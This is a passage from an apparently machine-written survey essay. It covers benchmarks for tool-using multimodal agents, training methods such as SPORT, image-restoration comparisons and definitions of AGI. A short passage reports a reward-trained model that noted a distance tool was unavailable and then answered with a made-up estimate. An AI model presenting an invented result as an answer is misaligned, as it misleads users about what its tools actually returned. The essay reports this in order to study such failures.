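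On tasks that need a branching plan, every method without the grammar scored 0. The answer format may explain these zeros, because OpenAGI's parser turns each answer into a single sequence of tools. With the grammar, GPT-4 scored 0.29 and Vicuna-7B scored 0.41, a difference that is hard to explain by planning ability.

A grammar's usefulness also depends on the rules people write into it. Li and colleagues wrote one for TravelPlanner, a text-only trip-planning benchmark, with rules covering budgets and common sense as well as data types. GPT-4's share of fully acceptable plans rose from 0.6% to 9.2%, but more than nine in ten plans still had a fault.

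### Training for GTA

Later studies trained controllers that accept images and tested them on GTA, whose requests don't name the tools. Realistic requests rarely come with a stored answer, so there is often no score to use as a reward. In *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced SPORT, a method that replaces the score with the judgement of another language model.

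SPORT starts with a language model that invents tasks and the files to go with them. At each step, the controller proposes five possible calls and a program runs them all. A second model, the verifier, compares the results and picks the best call, and the controller continues from there. Each rejected call forms a pair with the chosen one, so a task with three steps yields 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. Training then minimises

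*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*a*⁺) / π₀(*a*⁺)] − β log[π(*a*⁻) / π₀(*a*⁻)]),

where *a*⁺ is the chosen call, *a*⁻ a rejected one, π a call's probability under the current model, π₀ its probability before this stage, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that limits how far the model drifts. The loss falls as the chosen call gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike RLTF, this method can learn from a good step in a task that ends in failure.

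All the methods in the table trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024. MAT is an earlier method that trains on demonstrations.

| Method | Training data | Correct answers on GTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66 of 156 (42.31%) |
| MAT | 20,000 demonstrations | 84 (53.85%) |
| SPORT alone | Pairs from the model's own attempts | 86 (55.13%) |
| MAT, then fixed pairs | Demonstrations, then pairs that favour GPT-4o's steps | 86 (55.13%) |
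| MAT, then SPORT | 20,000 demonstrations, 16,000 pairs | 94 (60.26%) |
| MATRIX | 28,500 tasks with demonstrations, 11,000 pairs | Published gain of 23% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages, which are all consistent with a total of 156, the number of GTA requests with a fixed answer. SPORT's gain over MAT is ten requests, so some of it could be due to chance. The comparison with fixed pairs suggests that trying calls and seeing their results helps more than copying a stronger model, though that difference is only eight requests.

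Much of what the controller learned from SPORT was probably how to write code that runs. Of the rejected calls, 82% produced a code error, compared with 18% of the chosen ones. After training, the share of the controller's code that ran without error rose from 84% to 92%. People agreed with the verifier's choice 82% of the time, so a fair number of the preference pairs are doubtful.

With the same tools, GPT-4o answered 57.05% of the GTA requests, slightly fewer than the trained 7-billion-parameter model. But on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that involve documents and web searches, GPT-4o scored 33.40% and the smaller model scored 20.61%.

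*MATRIX* uses the same two stages with more data. GPT-4o-mini generated the demonstrations, and automatic checks cut 43,500 candidate tasks to 28,500. The first stage trains the controller on the reasoning and tool calls but leaves out the final answers, so that it must rely on its tools instead of memory.

SPORT's training tasks use the same toolkit as its tests. A controller could therefore improve by learning how these particular tools behave, and that gain might disappear when a developer renames or replaces a tool.

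### What happens when the tools change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a deliberately simple, text-only system. Its 12 tools look up places on a map, measure distances and calculate ticket prices. The places are from Beijing but have random strings for names, so that a model can't answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples and tested it on 880 others involving different places.

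They compared two kinds of training. One model learned to copy demonstrations. The other learned from rewards, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. Its training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question with one another, whereas RLTF compares each attempt with a moving average. Lv and colleagues then changed one aspect of the test at a time. Where they repeated a change on three tools, the table gives the average accuracy:

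| Change at test time | Untrained | Demonstrations | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 82% | 91% |
| A field in the call format has a new name | 32% | 82% | 92% |
| A discount rule changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28% | 69% | 92% |
| A tool has a random code for a name | 22% | 65% | 86% |
| A tool keeps its name but does a different job | 21% | 50% | 69% |
| A tool returns an error that names its replacement | 23% | 57% | 89% |
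| A tool returns nothing | 20% | 55% | 63% |
| The whole system covers medical services | 27% | 59% | 88% |
| The tools depend on one another in a different order | 20% | 40% | 44% |

Training still helped in every row, but the model that copied demonstrations lost much more when the tools changed. It often called a tool by its familiar name even when its description showed the tool now did something else. When an error message included the name of a replacement, the model tended to carry on as if the original call had worked. This makes sense because every call in its demonstrations had succeeded, while the model trained with rewards had to deal with errors to earn a reward.

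Neither model handled the last change well. To find a place's phone number from its name, the original tools first look up the coordinates and then use them to get the number. The changed tools get the number directly from the name. Both models often still looked up the coordinates first, even though the descriptions set out the new procedure. After 600 training steps, the model that copied demonstrations got only 15% right, less than the untrained model, but it recovered to 40% by step 800.

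Training on demonstrations also reduced how often the model refused to answer when an essential tool failed and no alternative existed, from 12% of the time to 0.2%. The model trained with rewards usually detected the failure but often answered anyway. In one case it wrote that the distance tool was unavailable and then estimated 10,000 metres. Every training question had an answer, so neither training method encouraged refusal.

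Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service, retrained both models and found the same trends. But the study covers only one small model and a dozen tools, and larger models may rely less on familiar names. RLTF and SPORT both use demonstrations before any feedback, so their results could fall anywhere between the two columns.

Lv and colleagues fixed many of these failures by altering 30% of the training demonstrations. They added errors, renamed tools or made the task impossible, and showed the model a suitable response. In the hardest case, where a tool keeps its name but does a different job, the loss of accuracy shrank from 50% to 4% of the original level. Refusals of impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The published table also appears to show a large improvement on reversed tool order, but the starting figures in that column match those for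 the move to medical services, so the benefit for reversed order is unclear.

Training on each kind of altered example mainly fixed the corresponding failure. Training on impossible tasks helped the model learn to refuse but barely helped it follow an error message, so developers have to anticipate the changes their users will encounter. A grammar like Formal-LLM's can accommodate a renamed or new tool without retraining, because someone can edit a rule. But the grammar can't detect a change that leaves the data types the same, such as a discount dropping from 0.5 to 0.1.

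## The same model with and without tools

The controllers that Ge and colleagues tested in 2023 worked only with text, so if a chain produced a correct German caption for a photo, an expert model must have read the photo. Most leading models now accept images, and some also produce them, so a single model can often write the caption alone. A correct answer therefore no longer proves that the model combined tools, even if it called some.

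Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, describe an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food picture. The agent wrote a short program, ran it and answered. But the program only reloaded the picture and displayed it unchanged, and a model without tools got the right answer on its first attempt. A better test is to run the same model on the same problems with and without tools and compare the scores.

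### VTC-Bench's three settings

In March 2026, *VTC-Bench* tested 19 models with and without tools. Its 680 problems fall into nine types, including reading damaged text, measuring parts, counting objects and interpreting charts. Each problem has a reference chain drawn from a set of 32 image operations, such as rotating, thresholding and edge detection. The chains average 5.04 steps and almost never repeat a tool.

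Every model worked in three settings. Alone, it answered directly from the image. With code, it wrote its own Python programs but could use only the listed operations. With the interface, it called ready-made versions of the operations by name and supplied the arguments. These are some of the results:

| Model (March 2026) | Alone | With code | With interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 44.41% | 51.18% | 51.03% |
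| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46.47% | 50.59% | 50.74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.03% | 44.56% | 40.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.09% | 36.03% | 39.85% |
| o3 | 31.91% | 36.62% | 36.76% |
| GPT-4o | 24.26% | 31.62% | 33.82% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.15% | 34.41% | 38.09% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 24.85% | 30.00% | 23.38% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest score, 51.18% with tools. The best score without tools was 46.47%, from Gemini 3.0 Flash, so most of the top models' performance didn't depend on tools. About four-fifths of the problems are multiple-choice. If each of those has four options, random guessing would score about 20% overall, and GPT-4o without tools did only slightly better.

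With 680 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has one of up to 2.7 points. A change of more than about 5 points is therefore unlikely to be chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-4o changed by more than that in both tool settings, and GPT-5.2 did so with code. The gains of 4 to 5 points for o3 and Gemini 3.0 Flash are probably real too, because both settings show gains and using the same problems throughout reduces the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of 2.06 points with code amounts to 14 problems and could easily be chance, especially as the model gained 1.76 points with the interface.

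None of the eight open Qwen3-VL models changed by more than 4 points in either direction, but seven did worse with code, and the average change across all eight was −1.9 points. The decline in seven models is more convincing than any single result. With the interface, the same models gained 0.3 points on average, so writing the programs was probably the harder part for them.

The tool settings also used a longer prompt, with instructions to look closely, apply one tool at a time and review each result. Part of the gain may come from these instructions.

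Tools helped much more with some problems than with others. With code, Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 348 problems, up from 302 without it. It gained 11 on colour (from 34 of 90 to 45) and 10 on damaged text (from 27 of 50 to 37), but lost 5 on counting. This is likely because a program can turn a page upright or measure the area of one colour exactly, but has to separate overlapping objects before it can count them. Some types have only 50 problems, so changes of a few mean little.

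### Short chains and familiar tools

*VTC-Bench* also measures how much of a model's tool use contributed to the answer. Starting from the final output, the scoring traces the steps back to the original image and keeps only the calls on that path. The efficiency is then

(calls on the path, summed over all problems) / (all calls, summed over all problems).

Suppose a model rotates a sideways photo the wrong way, returns to the original, rotates it correctly and crops the sign it needs to read. It has made three calls, but only the second rotation and the crop lead to the final image, so its efficiency on that problem is 2/3. These figures come from the interface setting:

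| Model | Calls per problem | Different tools per problem | Calls on the path | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.23 | 4.08 | 2.22 | 17% | 41% |
| o3 | 9.77 | 3.47 | 1.68 | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5.04 | 2.72 | 1.84 | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 2.26 | 1.81 | 1.38 | 61% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 63% | 51% |

GPT-5.2 made six tool calls for every one that contributed. Some of the other five were probably failures, but the measure also counts useful checks as waste. For example, if a model tries two thresholds and keeps the better one, the discarded attempt counts as waste even though it helped the model choose. Efficiency also doesn't predict success well. The two Gemini 3.0 models had almost the same score, although Flash made fewer than half as many calls, and GPT-4o was efficient mainly because it attempted little.

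All the models' useful chains were much shorter than the reference chains. The paper's explanation is that the models stopped too early, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's chains of more than two steps did have above-average accuracy. But Flash solved half the problems with an average of 1.2 useful calls, so many of the problems can't require close to five steps from a model that can already read the image. Grading Flash's plans against the reference chains would therefore penalize many correct answers.

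The models also relied on a few familiar tools. Zooming in, selecting a range of colours and rotating were among the most common calls, while many of the 32 operations were rarely used. Models could make serious mistakes when they tried less familiar tools. In one case, a model guessed where to draw circles and lines on an image instead of first extracting coordinates. In another, a model accepted a tool's output as the answer without checking it against the picture.

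To separate planning from the rest of the work, the researchers also put the reference chain in the prompt, so the models no longer had to choose the tools. Gemini 3.0 Flash and a mid-sized Qwen model improved somewhat, but DeepEyes, a small model trained to use tools, barely improved. Choosing the tools was therefore only part of the difficulty. The models still had to set the arguments correctly, interpret the results and reason from them to an answer.

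### The benefit depends on the tasks

The choice of problems in a benchmark can make tools look more or less useful. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) designed *TIR-Bench* to contain problems that a model could not solve by looking alone. Its 1,215 examples include jigsaws of up to 36 pieces, mazes, upside-down text and questions about what percentage of a picture an object covers. In the coverage questions, the wrong options differ from the right answer by eight percentage points, which is hard to judge by eye but easy for a program that counts pixels.

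On these tasks, o3 scored 46% with a code interpreter, the best result in November 2025, and 19 points less without one. The best model without tools was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 28.9%, and random guessing would have scored 13.5%. On *VTC-Bench*, o3 gained less than 5 points from code. The two studies ran it in different software, but much of the difference probably comes from the problems. A model's benefit from tools is therefore not fixed, and a gain on jigsaws is weak evidence of a gain on captions.

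Li, Zhong and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model to read rotated text. One set of training examples gave only the question and the answer, while the other gave the whole solution, in which the model first turns the image and then reads it. Training on whole solutions worked much better, so tools can help a model learn a task as well as perform it.

VisualToolBench, originally called IRIS, is closer to ordinary use. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) presents its 1,204 tasks, collected from people with knowledge of medicine, finance, sports and other fields. About half the tasks are conversations with several turns. The model has six tools, including web search, a calculator and a Python tool that can edit images in any way.

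In one task, the user uploads a restaurant menu and asks for the price of a gluten-free 14-inch pizza with one topping. The pizza costs $13 and the gluten-free crust adds $3, so the answer is $16. Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the pizza's price as $14 and answered $17. A grader checks each answer against weighted criteria, and a model passes only if it meets all the important ones. Gemini earned 8 of the 17 points for adding the crust charge correctly and explaining its sum, but it failed the task.

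GPT-5 had the best pass rate in October 2025, at 18.68% in its "think" setting. The ICLR 2026 version of *Beyond Seeing* reports a new best of 27.39%, from Gemini 3 Pro. Both figures are low partly because contributors kept a task only if at least two of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it. This filter also makes those three models look weaker against GPT-5 than they would on an unfiltered set.

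Errors of perception, like the misread menu, made up 72% of GPT-5's mistakes, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 82% of Claude Opus 4.1's. Removing the tools lowered GPT-5's pass rate by 11% to 14% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7%, even though cropping and enlarging should help with such errors.

These percentages could be percentage points or shares of the original score. GPT-5 passed about 17% of the tasks with tools. A drop of 14 points would leave it with less than 3%, so nearly all of its passes would depend on tools. A drop of 14% of its score would be only 2.4 points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference. Gemini's rise would then be a negligible 0.3 points, or about four tasks. A weaker prompt also lowered GPT-5's score about as much as removing the tools did, although all the tools were still available. GPT-5's result therefore reflects how strongly it was prompted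 to use tools as well as whether it had them.

Removing tools also took less away from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made 1,082 tool calls over the whole benchmark, fewer than one per task, while GPT-5 made 3,805 and o3 made 6,004. Tools also hardly changed its score on *VTC-Bench*. But Gemini 3.0 Pro gained almost 7 points there, so the lack of benefit was specific to one generation of Gemini.

### The same model in different tool systems

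Even a model that benefits from tools can do badly if the software around it is poor. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OWLViz*, tested GPT-4o alone and in several systems that gave it tools. Their 248 questions concern photos that are dark, blurred or crowded, or that contain only a small clue to a fact that the model has to look up. The table gives the share of answers that matched the stored answer exactly, and the share that another language model judged to have the same meaning:

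| GPT-4o's setup | Exact match | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 16.33% | 19.52% |
| HF Agent | 18.32% | 24.08% |
| DynaSaur | 16.23% | 26.67% |
| HYDRA | 10.75% | 12.35% |
| ViperGPT | 7.56% | 12.35% |
| LLaVA-Plus | 0.00% | 2.50% |

Each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so HF Agent's two-point lead in exact matches could be luck. DynaSaur's seven-point lead under the looser rule is less likely to be luck, but it still could be. The losses with ViperGPT and LLaVA-Plus are too large to be due to chance. People answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, usually in under a minute, so the questions were not unreasonable.

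DynaSaur often didn't use its tools, and instead wrote its reasoning as comments in a program and then answered directly. When Nguyen and colleagues told it to check each answer with at least one tool, it used a much wider range of them, including object detectors and text readers, but its score on 100 questions rose only from 9% to 11%.

One example suggests why. A user shows a photo of a plot of land for sale and asks for the name of the shop across the street. DynaSaur read the sign, searched for the address and looked for businesses nearby. This plan was sensible, but its answer, "Starbucks Coffee", was wrong. A search for nearby businesses doesn't show which one faces the plot, and DynaSaur had no map with street-level pictures.

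### Problems that tools fix and problems that tools spoil

An unchanged total can hide a lot of movement. If tools rescue 50 answers and ruin another 50, the score stays the same, although the tools changed 100 results. Guo, Yu and colleagues therefore compared results problem by problem. They studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two open models that write code to crop, enlarge or measure images. For the version without tools, they used the same models with a prompt that forbade code. The table covers only the problems on which each model called a tool:

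| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tools made about as many answers wrong as they corrected. Their effect on DeepEyesV2 also varied by benchmark. Removing them lowered its score from 41.5 to 33.1 on one test of detailed scenes but raised it from 814 to 866 out of 1,000 on a test of reading text.

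Guo, Yu and colleagues also trained a third model on similar data without any tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved by this model or by DeepEyesV2 without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

Those two percentages make the tools look slightly less useful than they were. A problem counts as solvable without tools if either of two models solves it, so there are two chances to solve it without tools. Thyme also called a tool on only 804 problems, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2, so most of the successes behind its 96.0% probably involved no tool call. But two runs of one model with the same tools would also disagree on some problems, so part of the remaining few per cent may be chance. The table avoids the first two difficulties and gives the clearer result.

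The researchers also tested what the calls contributed by keeping the code that DeepEyesV2 had written but replacing its output with an empty placeholder. Whether the model answered correctly stayed the same for 90.0% of questions about real-world photos. When they kept the output and removed the code, the figure was 82.8%, about the same as with no tools. DeepEyesV2's answers apparently depended more on having written a call than on what the call returned. Writing the code may be a way of thinking through the problem.

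Both models have only about 7 billion parameters, and the problems come from established benchmarks that such models can often solve from the image alone. The result shouldn't be extended to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0 Pro, which made clear gains on *VTC-Bench*. It does seem typical of open models, though. *Act Wisely* (2026) finds that many of them call tools whenever they can, even when they could answer directly, and describes this as "blind tool-use reasoning".

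### One image model instead of several repairs

The studies so far concern questions about images, but OpenAGI's tasks with damaged photos require a repaired picture. In 2023, this took a separate expert model for each kind of damage and a controller to put them in order. A general image model can now repair the photo in one step, given an instruction such as "remove the noise and blur", so an agent doesn't need to plan a chain of experts if the result is good enough.

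Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, tested Google's image model of that name on 14 jobs and 40 datasets. They gave it short written instructions and no training for the jobs. The table compares its PSNR, in decibels, with the best specialist and with Restormer, the type of model that OpenAGI uses for denoising and deblurring:

| Job | Nano Banana Pro | Restormer | Best specialist |
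|---|---|---|---|
| Remove real camera noise (PolyU) | 22.82 | Not given | 37.65 |
| Remove heavy artificial noise (McMaster) | 21.57 | 20.47 | 26.61 |
| Remove motion blur (GoPro) | 21.41 | 32.92 | 33.33 |
| Remove defocus blur (DPDD) | 20.18 | 25.98 | 26.27 |
| Remove light rain (Rain200L) | 26.05 | 40.99 | 41.71 |
| Enlarge (DIV2K) | 20.29 | Not given | 24.58 |

PSNR is a logarithmic scale,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

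where MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the result and the original. Every 10 decibels therefore means a factor of ten in squared error. On real camera noise, the general model was 14.83 decibels behind, so its squared error was about 30 times as large. The one job on which it beat Restormer is less impressive than it looks, because a PSNR of 20 is so low that this version of Restormer had probably learned from much lighter noise.

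PSNR exaggerates the gap in some respects. It gives a low score to a picture shifted by a few pixels, even if nobody can see the difference. Nano Banana Pro returned pictures of varying sizes, which Zuo and colleagues had to resize, and it sometimes added scenery beyond the edges of the original. Many of the specialists had also trained on photos from the same datasets. However, when Nano Banana Pro returned an irrelevant picture or left the noise in place, the researchers repeated the request until it worked, so its denoising scores leave out its worst failures.

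Nano Banana Pro did best on NIQE, which estimates how natural a picture looks without comparing it with the original. It beat every specialist on this measure on all three sets of photos for enlargement. Its pictures looked sharp and clean but often contained details that the originals didn't.

### Attractive pictures and faithful ones

A fairer contest would use specialists that also invent plausible detail. Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, compared a newer Google model with four of them, on photos with damage such as blur, old film and surveillance-camera quality:

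| Model (April 2026) | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MANIQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 22.54 | 0.222 | 0.394 |
| PiSA-SR | 22.74 | 0.237 | 0.468 |
| DiffBIR | 21.86 | 0.273 | 0.478 |
| TSD-SR | 21.44 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| HYPIR | 21.31 | 0.240 | 0.407 |

Here the general model performed about as well as the specialists. It had the best LPIPS and almost the best PSNR. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move its PSNR between 22.0 and 23.4, a range larger than its gap to PiSA-SR. It did especially well on small faces and hands, but PiSA-SR was ahead by more than a decibel on pictures of text.

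Twenty people also rated the five models' results on 20 images, and Nano Banana 2 had the highest average rating. It had the lowest MANIQA score, so on these images that metric did not match the human ratings it is meant to predict. But the raters mostly rewarded sharpness and rich detail and rarely took off marks for shifted colours or an altered background, so their preference doesn't show that the restorations were accurate.

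Nano Banana 2 sometimes made serious alterations, such as adding objects or people, changing the shape of things, or colouring a black-and-white photo without being asked. Sun and colleagues tried 12 prompts on 35 images and counted these cases. They found an average of 2 per prompt when the prompt didn't mention keeping the original content, and 0.5 when it did.

Whether one model can replace the chain depends on what the user needs the picture for. Someone who wants an attractive version of a damaged family photo may well prefer the general model's result, and won't have to choose the order of the repairs. Someone who needs to read a licence plate should not rely on it. In one test by Zuo and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro turned the words "GE CANADA" on a blurred photo into "OE CANADA", and in others it gave people different faces. A reader could easily miss the wrong letter because it is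 sharp, with no blur to show that the text is uncertain.

The same risk applies when the restored photo is only a step towards an answer. If a general model changes the number on a jersey from 22 to 27 while sharpening the photo, the question answering model that comes next will report 27 with no sign of a problem. OpenAGI's metric for restored photos might not detect the change, because it compares the overall content of two images and a single digit has little effect on that. A model that can answer directly from the blurred photo avoids this error, though it may misread the number.

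These studies compare general models with single specialists, not with chains of them. A single specialist is weakest on photos with several kinds of damage at once, which AgenticIR and OPERA were built to handle, so the results don't show whether one request to a general model beats a well-planned chain.

*An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) found that GPT-4o's image generator changed the shape of a face while removing noise, whereas InstructIR, a specialist restoration model that also takes written instructions, kept the picture consistent with the input. *A Preliminary Study on GPT-Image Generation Model for Image Restoration* (2025) found that GPT-4o distorted shapes, moved objects and altered the viewpoint. In the same study, combining GPT-4o's output with conventional restoration models brought the structure closer to the original without making the picture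 less attractive. In that arrangement, the general image model becomes one more expert in the chain, and the controller has to decide when a photo needs it.

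## What the scores show about general capability

Ge and colleagues named their benchmark after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI with as wide a range of abilities as a person. They acknowledge that there is no single defined path to AGI, but they call the combination of language models and expert models a promising approach. They also hope that OpenAGI will help researchers assess progress. Captioning noisy photos in German is a long way from general intelligence, so a lot depends on the argument that connects the two. It goes roughly like this:

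1. People solve new and complicated problems by acquiring skills, reusing them and combining them.
2. A controller that combines expert models does the same, with each expert as one skill.
3. A controller that gets better at combining experts is therefore a step towards general intelligence.

People clearly combine abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of following a film, which takes hearing, sight and working memory. But the argument starts from acquiring skills as well as combining them, and OpenAGI tests only the combining. Its expert models are already trained, so a controller without a colourising model has to leave a photo grey, even though a person could learn to colour it with practice.

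An expert model is also only loosely comparable to a human skill. A bilingual person captioning a photo in German can look at the photo again while choosing the words, and may notice that the "sheep" is a dog. Neither OpenAGI's translator nor a text-only controller can look at the photo. Such a controller has a real ability, like that of a manager who sends work from one specialist to the next, but it can't check the work.

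The conclusion also generalizes from one ability to intelligence as a whole. Getting better at combining expert models brings a system closer to general intelligence only if weakness at this was holding it back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power.

### The case for counting tools

The best argument for OpenAGI's approach is that a few skills can serve many requests. Fourteen experts can form more than two million sequences of six different experts. No controller can practise them all, so one that handles unfamiliar combinations must have learned something more general than a set of answers. Such a system could also gain a new ability whenever somebody adds a tool.

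It also seems reasonable to judge a system with the tools it will have in use, since a user who wants a German caption doesn't care which model read the photo. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly defines AGI by what a system can do, whichever component does it. For his purposes, AGI is an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. By that standard, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

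OpenAGI supports the argument about combinations less than the two million orders suggest, because a lookup table and one fixed rule are enough to plan its tasks. A controller that has learned the rule can handle a combination it has never seen, but it may be unable to plan anything that doesn't fit the rule. Because the tool list is fixed and the sentences follow templates, OpenAGI measures a narrow skill.

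The experts may also supply most of the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 without a set of expert models, on abilities that psychologists test in people. Their definition of AGI is an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities drawn from over a century of test results. These are the parts closest to OpenAGI's tasks, with the totals:

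| Ability | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreting images and video | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Generating images and video | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten broad abilities | 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 had the highest overall score on OpenAGI in 2023, although most of the tasks start from a damaged photo and GPT-4 has no points here for anything visual. The expert models handled all the images. GPT-4 also has no points for planning, the main thing a controller has to contribute itself. The sample planning question is about a 14-day trip to three cities, with a fixed stay in each, few direct flights, and a friend to meet between two dates. Only some orders of the cities satisfy every condition, whereas OpenAGI's image repairs will run in any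 order. Planning counts for a single point, so a zero doesn't mean GPT-4 could not plan at all, but it does suggest that a model can get the top score on OpenAGI without being good at harder kinds of planning.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at a task and still be unable to do anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to account for priors (what the system knows at the start), experience (what it sees while learning) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test differs from what it has seen). Without the information theory that makes these terms exact, the idea is roughly

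intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Suppose two controllers start with the same knowledge and both reach a score of 0.6 with an unfamiliar tool, one after five trial runs and the other after five hundred. They would rank equally on OpenAGI, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

OpenAGI's published scores don't provide most of the terms in this formula. The language models had already been trained on a great deal of text about noisy photos and denoisers, so their priors were large and unmeasured. The few-shot examples were often close to the test requests, so the generalisation difficulty was low. The few-shot and trained scores reflect learning from a small number of tasks, which is the kind of result that matters in Chollet's account, but the test involved no new tools.

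A better test could give the controller a tool that accepts one photo and returns another, under a meaningless name such as K7. The controller would have to run K7 on a few photos to find out that it removes haze, and then use it in a plan. The researcher would score the result and count the trial runs. This would measure skill acquisition in the setting that OpenAGI was built for.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of intelligence. If learning efficiently is even part of general intelligence, a benchmark that never requires the controller to learn a tool can't measure all of it.

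Recent models are much better at learning efficiently than GPT-5 was. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's work, now includes ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to succeed there. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its 2026 model of that name, reports a score of 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, adds that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. These results are much more direct evidence of efficient learning than any score on OpenAGI.

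The surrounding software affected this result too. According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, the 99.9% came from a setup with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's chart compared that score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. If ordinary products also keep that reasoning, the setup is a fair test of the system, but the chart exaggerates the improvement in the model. MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

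### Tools that hide a model's gaps

A system that does well only because its tools compensate for its weaknesses would not satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a strength makes up for a serious weakness and creates "a brittle illusion of general capability". For example, a model that often misremembers facts can search for them, which makes its answers more accurate but doesn't improve its memory. Search also hides the fact that the model has no memory of its own experience. Their other example is an agent that keeps all its notes in a very long prompt. This is expensive, and they argue that it fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

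None of OpenAGI's tasks depends on an earlier one, so a controller with no lasting memory can score as well as one with it. An agent would need that memory if a user corrected a German caption on Monday, asked it always to use "Strand" for "beach", and uploaded another photo on Friday. The agent would need a record of Monday's conversation and would have to know that it applies to the new photo. A search engine can find the German for "beach" but not this user's preference.

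Someone who judges the whole system could reply that the developer only has to add another tool, such as a file where the agent notes each user's preferences. If the agent uses the right word on Friday and keeps doing so for months, it seems odd to deny that the system remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this view than they first appear, since they suggest that long-term memory might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. So a separate component can count as a real ability, at least if it becomes part of how the model works.

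The disagreement is then mostly about how much of an ability a tool provides. OpenAGI's captioner returns one sentence about a photo. That is enough for a caption, but not for a controller that has to determine whether a dog in the photo is wearing a collar, unless the sentence mentions it. A person who can see the photo can do both, and can answer many other questions that nobody thought of in advance. Adding a question answering model lets the system answer some of these too. A tool provides the whole ability only if the system can rely on it in the same range of situations that a person could handle, including after the tool fails or changes. Controllers trained on fixed tools often did badly when those tools changed, so good results with familiar tools are not enough to show that the system has the whole ability.

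A total score, like a tool, can hide a gap in ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system can get 9 points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new. GPT-5's total of 57 includes a zero for memory storage. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 a 0. That is too harsh, since GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4, but it shows how much the choice of average matters. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

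*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, credits their definition with a precise reference group, the well-educated adult, but finds that it doesn't specify whether good performance in response to prompts is enough. A controller that writes excellent plans when prompted but never acts unprompted could count as generally intelligent under one reading but not another.

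### Construct validity

Both sides of this dispute need to know what a score measures. Psychologists face the same problem because they can't observe traits such as personality directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The connection between a German caption and general intelligence is less obvious than the one between a ruler and length, so it needs evidence.

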